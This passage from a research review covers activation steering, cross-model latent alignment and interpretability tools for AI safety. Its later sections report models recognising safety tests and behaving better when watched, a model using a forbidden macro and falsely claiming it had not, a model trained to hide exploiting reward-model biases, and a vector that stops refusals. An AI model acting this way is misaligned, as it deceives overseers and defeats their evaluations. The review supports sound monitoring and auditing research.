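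In the experiment, manifold steering moved the model's answer through the days in order. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of a straight path, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single answer on the list.

To measure how natural each path was, the team fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. At each point on a path, they measured the distance from the steered output p to the nearest point q on this curve,

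−log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

and integrated it over the path to get an energy. Lower energy means that the steered outputs stay closer to ordinary ones. The table also gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation along curve | Correlation along straight line | Energy along curve | Energy along straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
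| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the energy was 2.8 times lower along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The paths they found matched the activation curve better than straight lines did (r² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42). This makes it less likely that the curve is just a by-product of how they averaged the activations.

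The idea extends to surfaces and video. When Llama learned a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words from its prompt, the team could steer along the rows and columns separately. In a small video model of a car climbing a hill, steering along the straight path made the car blurred or its position ambiguous, then made it jump suddenly, while steering along the curved path moved it smoothly.

Each method can be described as taking the shortest route under a different measure of distance. In linear steering, a step counts the same everywhere. In manifold steering, steps count as shorter where ordinary activations are common and longer elsewhere. The reverse test measures a step v by how much it changes the output, which is essentially the measure ‖Jv‖² introduced for image generators, with output probabilities in place of pixels. These distances are also one possible way to define "natural". Researchers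 could measure how far Hewitt's vectors push a model from its ordinary activations, and whether vectors that keep it close ever produce different behaviours at different strengths.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem with predictions of numbers. It steered activations for a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100 towards those for a mean of 700. Along a straight path, the predicted distribution had become much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. This would happen if the model mixed the two distributions, since an equal mix has a standard deviation of about 224. Following the curve instead moved the mean to 500 and kept the predictions close to the intended shape.

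Both kinds of path in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment start and end at the same activations, so manifold steering helps most when a user wants an intermediate value. It needs examples at known positions along the curve, which are easy to collect for ages but not for politeness or honesty. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labelled averages and for a known cyclic or sequential order. Its method reliably reached the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, but it followed more natural paths than the other methods only when the number of possible answers was small.

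### Directions that depend on the starting point

A simpler compromise is to compute the added vector from the activation itself. In the example with four seasons, moving one season forward is a rotation that turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so the edit has to add

(−x − y, x − y)

This gives (−1, 1) for winter and (1, −1) for summer, and each leads to the next season. Changing only the strength, as in Astra's edit to Qwen, would not be enough, because the steps from winter to spring and from spring to summer point in different directions.

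*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tested low-rank edits on a toy classification task. The edits beat fixed vectors when the activation space was constrained or the required change was complex, but needed more data than fixed vectors when the task was easy.

A sample's starting point may also explain why steering is unreliable. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) notes that the same vector can work on one sample and fail on the next. Gao's model has a central axis and a perpendicular plane divided into sectors, only some of which are sensitive to steering. If this is right, averaging over more examples won't make a fixed vector reliable, because the average doesn't depend on which sector a new sample is in.

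## Do different models learn matching latent spaces?

A direction that works in one network usually does nothing useful in another, even when both have learned the same things. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small autoencoder on handwritten digits several times, changing only random factors such as the starting weights. Each run arranged the digits in much the same pattern, but rotated by a different angle. If one run stores the slant of a digit along (1, 0) and another run's space is rotated by 90 degrees, the second stores slant along (0, 1), so adding (1, 0) there changes something else.

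Latent-space alignment means fitting one model's latent space to another's so that corresponding points match. This is unrelated to aligning a model's behaviour with what people want. REPA builds such a match into a generator during training, whereas the methods below search for one between already trained models.

### Fitting a map on paired examples

The simplest method is to run the same inputs through both models, which gives pairs of vectors xᵢ and zᵢ, and find the matrix W that minimises

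Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) used this formula to translate words. It fitted W on word pairs with known translations, multiplied a new word's vector by W, and looked up the nearest word in the other language.

W can stretch and shear the space as well as turn it. Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter method that allows only rotations and reflections. If the rows of X and Z are the paired vectors, each set centred on its mean, the best rotation is

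R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of ZᵀX

Suppose (1, 0) in one model's latent space matches (0, 1) in another's, and (0, 1) matches (−1, 0). The map between the spaces is then a 90-degree rotation, which takes the direction (2, 1) in the first model to (−1, 2) in the second.

Real models usually also differ by an offset, so h_B ≈ M h_A + b. A steering vector n is a difference between two points, so b cancels and the vector becomes Mn. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that probes transform differently. A probe w computes the score w·h_A. If M′ is the reverse map, replacing h_A with its estimate M′h_B gives (M′ᵀw)·h_B, so the probe for model B is M′ᵀw.

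### Relative representations

Moschella and colleagues avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a set of anchors, which are examples that both models can process, and describe every point by its cosine similarities to them:

r(x) = ( cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ) )

If two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a point at (0.8, 0.6) has the relative representation (0.8, 0.96), which lists its cosine similarities to the anchors. A 90-degree rotation moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) and the point to (−0.6, 0.8), but the cosines stay the same. Doubling every vector also leaves them unchanged, but doubling only the first coordinate of the original vectors would raise the first cosine to 0.94. The method therefore relies on the two spaces differing by little more than a rotation and a change of scale.

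That assumption holds fairly well for two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 after conversion with 300 anchors.

Moschella and colleagues also joined the encoder of one model to the decoder or classifier of another without further training. A classifier trained on English product reviews scored 83 out of 100 on Spanish reviews encoded by a Spanish model, compared with 44 without the conversion and 90 on English reviews. With a Japanese encoder it scored only 66. ImageNet classifiers' scores fell more, from 73–82 with their own encoders to 31–62 with other models' encoders.

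### Translation without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dropped the need for paired examples. They worked with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, mostly for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages. Small networks map the vectors into a shared space and out again into either model's space. If F₁ translates from the first model to the second and F₂ translates back, training has four goals:

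- Discriminators, as in a GAN, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should be unchanged.
- A round trip should end where it began, so ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² should be small.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

This can work only if the cloud of vectors has an irregular shape. If the cloud were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well, which is why unlabelled data could not separate smile from hair length. Text embeddings form clusters and gaps, and if two models arrange these clusters and gaps alike, their clouds should fit together in only one way.

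Jha and colleagues tested a translation by checking whether the nearest real vector belonged to the same passage. The table covers pairs of models built on different base networks. CLIP is the image-and-text model that StyleCLIP uses.

| Test | Vectors to choose from | Correct vector nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Text like that used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
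| To or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

This is a strong result on familiar text for a method that never sees a matching pair. The accompanying cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.87 are less informative. For one pair of models, a baseline method reached the same cosine similarity as vec2vec (0.83) but almost never found the right passage, while vec2vec found it 84 per cent of the time.

The method also needs a lot of data. For another pair, accuracy was 92 per cent with a million vectors from the first model, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best run. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations. The original method's results point to a security risk for anyone who stores embeddings. With some model pairs, text reconstructed from translated vectors revealed information about up to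 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Jha and colleagues built on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that as models grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they train on images or text. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photos and captions would be two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

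Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove it for an idealised case, in which a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The best such model satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

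If images and text both record every event exactly, the probabilities on the right are the same for both, and so are the dot products. But real captions leave out most of what is in a photo, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, can't be fully expressed in a photo. More detailed captions raised the measured agreement, as this argument predicts.

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues took pictures with captions and found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, but it means that more than eight neighbours in ten still differed.

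### Correcting for model size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models using the similarities between all pairs of examples in each. Its score for two unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of dimensions, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, so the best match can score high by chance.

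The correction is to shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with τ = 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with τ = 0.42. Both have a calibrated score of 0.14, so the apparent gain disappears.

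Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close together but not on how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Others have questioned how to read this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that measures can give conflicting results because each defines a match differently. Noise also affects the raw score, which according to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) depends partly on how strongly the language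 model reacts to the details of a particular caption. A low score may therefore hide better agreement about the scene itself.

Even perfect scores would leave a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not show that models represent reality, because they might have learned the same spurious correlation.

### Carrying steering vectors between language models

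Steering is a stronger test than similarity scores, because a vector moved into another model passes only if it changes what that model does. Early experiments used related models. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) moved a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models with between 124 million and 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion version, where most had effects similar to the originals.

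Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. A vector that stops the small model from refusing harmful requests, once mapped into the large model, worked about as well as the large model's own vector, though each measurement averaged only 15 answers. On multiple-choice tests of other behaviours, the effects of the mapped vectors and the large model's own vectors correlated strongly for most tasks. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested transfer between the same two models by trying to change the language of the answers. This worked well for some languages and almost completely failed for others.

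The two Gemma models share a tokeniser and much of their design. Sadeghi and Becker tested transfer between different families, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to transfer difference-of-means vectors between models. They then compared each transferred vector with the target model's own vector, at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. The table gives the transferred result as a share of the target's own result. For probes, this is the share of performance above chance.

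| Concept | Probe | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| Not knowing an answer | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Steering lost more than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons for truthfulness and sentiment. Part of the gap is because the probes were already nearly perfect, which compresses the differences between them. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and still did better than steering in 9 of the 12. The maps also explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variation in texts about the concepts, compared with 48 to 70 per cent in neutral text. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore be due to poor maps rather than differences between the models.

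A high success rate for transferred steering vectors can be weak evidence of transfer if the baseline is also high. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered model pairs, in which the win rate was 71.0 per cent with transferred vectors, 68.0 per cent with the models' own vectors and 65.7 per cent at baseline. There was therefore little steering effect for the transfer to preserve.

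A transferred vector can work without closely matching the direction of the target model's own vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that emotion vectors had little selective effect when injected directly into another model. Maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photos restored the effect in the four model pairings that involved Ministral-3. The maps worked even for vectors derived from text, whose cosine similarity to the target's own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29.

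### One rotation for many words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared directions by what they do to the output. For each word t they computed

v = Jᵀu

where u is the word's vector at the output and J is the average Jacobian from a chosen layer to the last one. To a first approximation, v is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, using 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families.

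The score includes side effects, since pushing a model towards "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of a rotated vector correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92 per cent of the best linear result.

The rotation also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took vectors such as "elephant" minus "dog" from language models and added them to the representation of one half of a picture of two dogs inside Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. In 92 per cent of tests, the model reported the new object only in that half. With a real photo of the object, it did so in 90 per cent.

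Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so its agreement with language models is less surprising. Image classifiers that had never seen text were a harder test. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model showed some transfer in both directions, but the effect was only 20 to 23 per cent as large as that of the receiving model's own vectors. In the classifiers, about two-thirds of the increase went to related classes. DINOv2, which learned without labels, showed no such match in its output directions, although its activations resemble those of language models.

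### What a successful transfer leaves open

A linear map between the two Gemma models contains about 8 million numbers, so a close fit to the texts it was fitted on is weak evidence that their latent spaces match. Transfer is better evidence because the map has to work for concepts that weren't used to fit it. In Murphy and Brostow's tests, rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs transferred nothing. A rotation that works is also stronger evidence than a general linear map that works, since a rotation can't stretch one space to fit the other. For models trained to predict words or classes, identifiability theory predicts a match only up to an invertible linear map, and it's still unclear why a rotation does nearly as well.

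These experiments also don't settle whether the shared structure comes from the world or from overlapping training data. When Murphy and Brostow removed the similarities that simple word statistics could explain, the CKA between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. This rules out the simplest training-data explanation, but the models could still have learned subtler patterns from the same web pages.

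Some of what makes a steering vector work also seems specific to its model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested vectors for ten traits and found that they predicted text from their own model more reliably than text from another. Testing whether vectors transfer between models could help separate what is shared from what is model-specific. Hewitt's trained vector, which produces four behaviours at four strengths, would be a good test case. If it produced all four behaviours in a second model, it would be unlikely to be a quirk of the first. If it failed to transfer but difference-of-means vectors succeeded, transfer could provide the definition of a "natural" direction that Hewitt asked for.

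## What can latent steering do for AI alignment, and how far can it be relied on?

Developers usually check a language model by reading its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This check is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

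A direction in activation space can be used to check a model without relying on its text. For example, we can monitor a model for flattery by taking the dot product of its activation h with a flattery direction n, which can also serve as a steering vector.

Monitoring activations has so far had a better record than steering them. Activations have helped auditors find problems that a model's text did not reveal, and steering has helped them test explanations of those problems. Steering is less dependable for correcting a deployed model, because a vector that helps on one input can have the opposite effect on another.

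### Probes for deception and reward hacking

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on scenarios such as concealing insider trading (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). The probes ranked deceptive answers above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The team still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

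Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies the same approach to reward hacking, getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. A probe needs little more than one dot product per token, so a developer can run it on every conversation. *Monitoring concepts*, an overview, lists *Detecting Strategic Deception* among several projects and estimates that the whole effort involves the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers.

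### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for directions that represent character traits. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts. The method starts from a written description of the trait:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out.
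2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the method drops answers that didn't follow their prompt.
3. The method averages the activations over the tokens of each answer and takes the difference of means.

The team tested the vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the model's activation along each vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This measurement had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Much of this correlation came from differences between very dissimilar system prompts. It was weaker among similar prompts, so the vectors may miss subtle changes.

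Persona vectors did better at tracking the effects of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that displayed a trait openly and on others that only contained mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems. The shift along each vector correlated with the change in the corresponding trait at 0.76 to 0.97. However, shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated with that change, at 0.34 to 0.86. A shift along the "evil" vector is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence of which trait has changed.

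The vectors can also screen training data in advance. For each example, the method compares the answer in the dataset with the answer that the model would have given by itself:

ΔP = average of ( h(dataset answer) − h(model's own answer) ) · n

If the dataset's answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.0, the difference, ΔP, is 2.0, and training will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers also average 3.0, ΔP is 0 and training should change little. In real chat data, this measure flagged examples that a filter based on a language model had missed. However, it requires generating a new answer for every example, which takes a lot of compute for a large dataset.

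### Adding a bad trait during training to prevent it

One way to correct a shift is to subtract the persona vector while the fine-tuned model runs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this reduced the unwanted traits but also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

Steering a model towards evil during training can keep it from becoming evil. Suppose the model's activation along the evil vector is 1, and the training data would be easiest to imitate at 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the steering vector supplies the 4 instead, the error signal changes the weights little in that direction. When the vector is removed after training, the activation returns to about 1.

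In the experiments, preventative steering limited the shift in personality and preserved MMLU accuracy better than subtracting the vector afterwards. A developer still has to know which trait to guard against. Both models were small, and the training runs were short compared with those of a commercial model.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

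OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They passed GPT-4o's activations through a sparse autoencoder before and after the fine-tuning that produces it, listed the dictionary entries whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one. The most influential entry was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers less common.

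The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which behavioural tests still found no misalignment. But fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove the measured misalignment, without ongoing steering.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that misaligned models share a mechanism. A direction taken from one misaligned model also suppressed misbehaviour in models that had learned to misbehave from different data.

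Individual neurons can help with the same kind of diagnosis. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and someone who tested only the models' answers could easily miss this.

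### Steering against the recognition of tests

A safety test is of little use if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind post, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising evaluations. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

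Anthropic used the same approach in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The auditors computed the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't say this. They added this vector at every layer, scaled so that a strength of 1 equals the average activation length at the middle layer. The text generally stayed coherent at strengths between −0.1 and 0.1.

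The 8 per cent has two possible explanations. Without signs of a test, the model may have behaved as it would in real use. Or the steering may have disturbed the model enough to make it act badly, whatever the vector represented. Auditors can check this by steering with an unrelated vector of the same length, which should also raise the rate if a general disturbance is the cause. Even with that control, 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves, because users don't talk to the steered version. The result is better evidence that the original 0 per cent was an underestimate.

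### Natural language autoencoders

Probes and persona vectors can find only what researchers already know to look for. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It is an autoencoder whose latent is a piece of text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises

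E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. An error signal can't pass back through written words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward when the reconstruction is closer.

Both copies first train on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after this step, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

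NLA descriptions helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were secretly a native speaker. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

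In an audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite being told not to, and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. According to the NLA, the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, though nothing in its written output did.

To check whether the model recognised tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and all the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Steering the model towards test recognition raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering it away lowered the share, as expected if the NLA measures something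 real.

However, the NLA missed some obvious cases. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily leave out a short remark. The share of transcripts flagged is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

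### Steering with edited descriptions

An NLA also offers a new way to make a steering vector. A researcher edits the description, passes both versions through the reconstructor, and takes the difference Δ between the two outputs. The edit is then

h′ = h + a·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation itself.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". Changing the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with the related words, made the model end on "mouse" or "house" in only about half of the attempts, and some of the lines were odd. This is weak evidence of planning, since the vector might just favour the word "mouse".

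Another experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered at a single token of the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit contained no request for odd numbers.

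### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help with a complete audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its pretraining data included synthetic documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the model's behavior.

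Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the relevant documents, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. The NLA helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number it found. The choice of layer also mattered, because the output of NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

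A serious weakness of NLAs is confabulation. Their descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read, such as quotations that aren't in it, and more training didn't reduce the rate. They are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and claims that recur over several tokens are also more reliable. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's motives this way. The critical essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* therefore argues that a verbaliser may invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor. In its best case studies, Anthropic answers this objection by confirming the description in another way, as it did with the faulty translations.

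### Where steering fails

A steering vector can improve the average score while making many answers worse. For example, a vector that raises the honesty score by 3 points on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the other half produces an average gain of 1 point.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested about 40 behaviours on two models. For several behaviours, the vector steered the model in the wrong direction on nearly half of the inputs. Some vectors had also partly captured irrelevant features of the examples, such as which letter marked the right answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the example prompts. All seven produced the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many inputs.

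Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. For example, the average of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is (2, 0), which points in roughly the same direction as both, but the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1, 0), which is far from the direction of either. Researchers can check this before steering, so widely differing directions are a useful warning sign. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a similar early result, that a feature's connections to later layers predict whether it will steer the model.

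Steering also commonly affects traits it wasn't meant to change. In 2024, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering left the model's general abilities mostly intact, but stronger steering damaged them. Even at moderate strengths, a feature could affect seemingly unrelated biases. For example, one that seemed to concern gender bias also changed the scores for age bias.

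Combining vectors adds to these problems. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots merged vectors for several behaviours into one, largely without success. One likely reason is that the vectors overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 2 of each moves the activation by 3 along both, which is 50 per cent more than intended. Correcting for overlap may not be enough, because the sum of Hewitt's trained vectors steers for an unrelated third task. Van der Weij and colleagues got more promising results by adding the vectors at different places in the network.

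The access that makes steering possible also lets people weaken a model's safeguards, which is a particular concern for models with public weights.

### Do models notice injected vectors?

Steering-based tests assume that the model responds to the content of the vector and not to being steered. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published in 2025, on whether models can tell that they are being steered. Lindsey added the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

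The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sometimes named the injected concept. The news article *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes* puts their best success rate at 20 per cent. Opus 4.1 reached 42 per cent when asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The effect disappeared if the concept was injected at too early or too late a layer.

A model can correctly describe its own state without having observed it. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models could appear to introspect while failing this stricter definition.

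Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish injected vectors from changes to the input text. This suggests that models detect that something is odd, but not that someone has altered their activations. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year of such experiments on many models and found that explanations that don't involve introspection could account for much of the apparent introspective ability in open-weight models. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, which makes their answers harder to interpret. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and leaves open whether the strongest closed models are different.

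The dispute over introspection may not matter much for safety tests, because even a model that only detects oddness could become more cautious when steered, making the test result falsely reassuring. This is probably a small problem for now, since detection rates are low even when researchers ask directly, and auditors don't normally ask. Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models improve. Auditors could watch for it by measuring how often an unrelated vector, at each strength they use, makes the model remark on something strange or change its behaviour.

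### What would count as proof of usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on which success would make the researchers more confident of progress towards safe AI. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is its main example. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better in that audit than more complex methods. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

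The team applied this standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but says this taught it little about how useful they were. It learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but objects that the team gives no procedure for noticing when a proxy task no longer reflects the real goal. Models' ability to recognise tests is a good example of the danger, since it made a 0 per cent misalignment score an unreliable proxy. Another critic, commenting on the announcement, argued that important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful.

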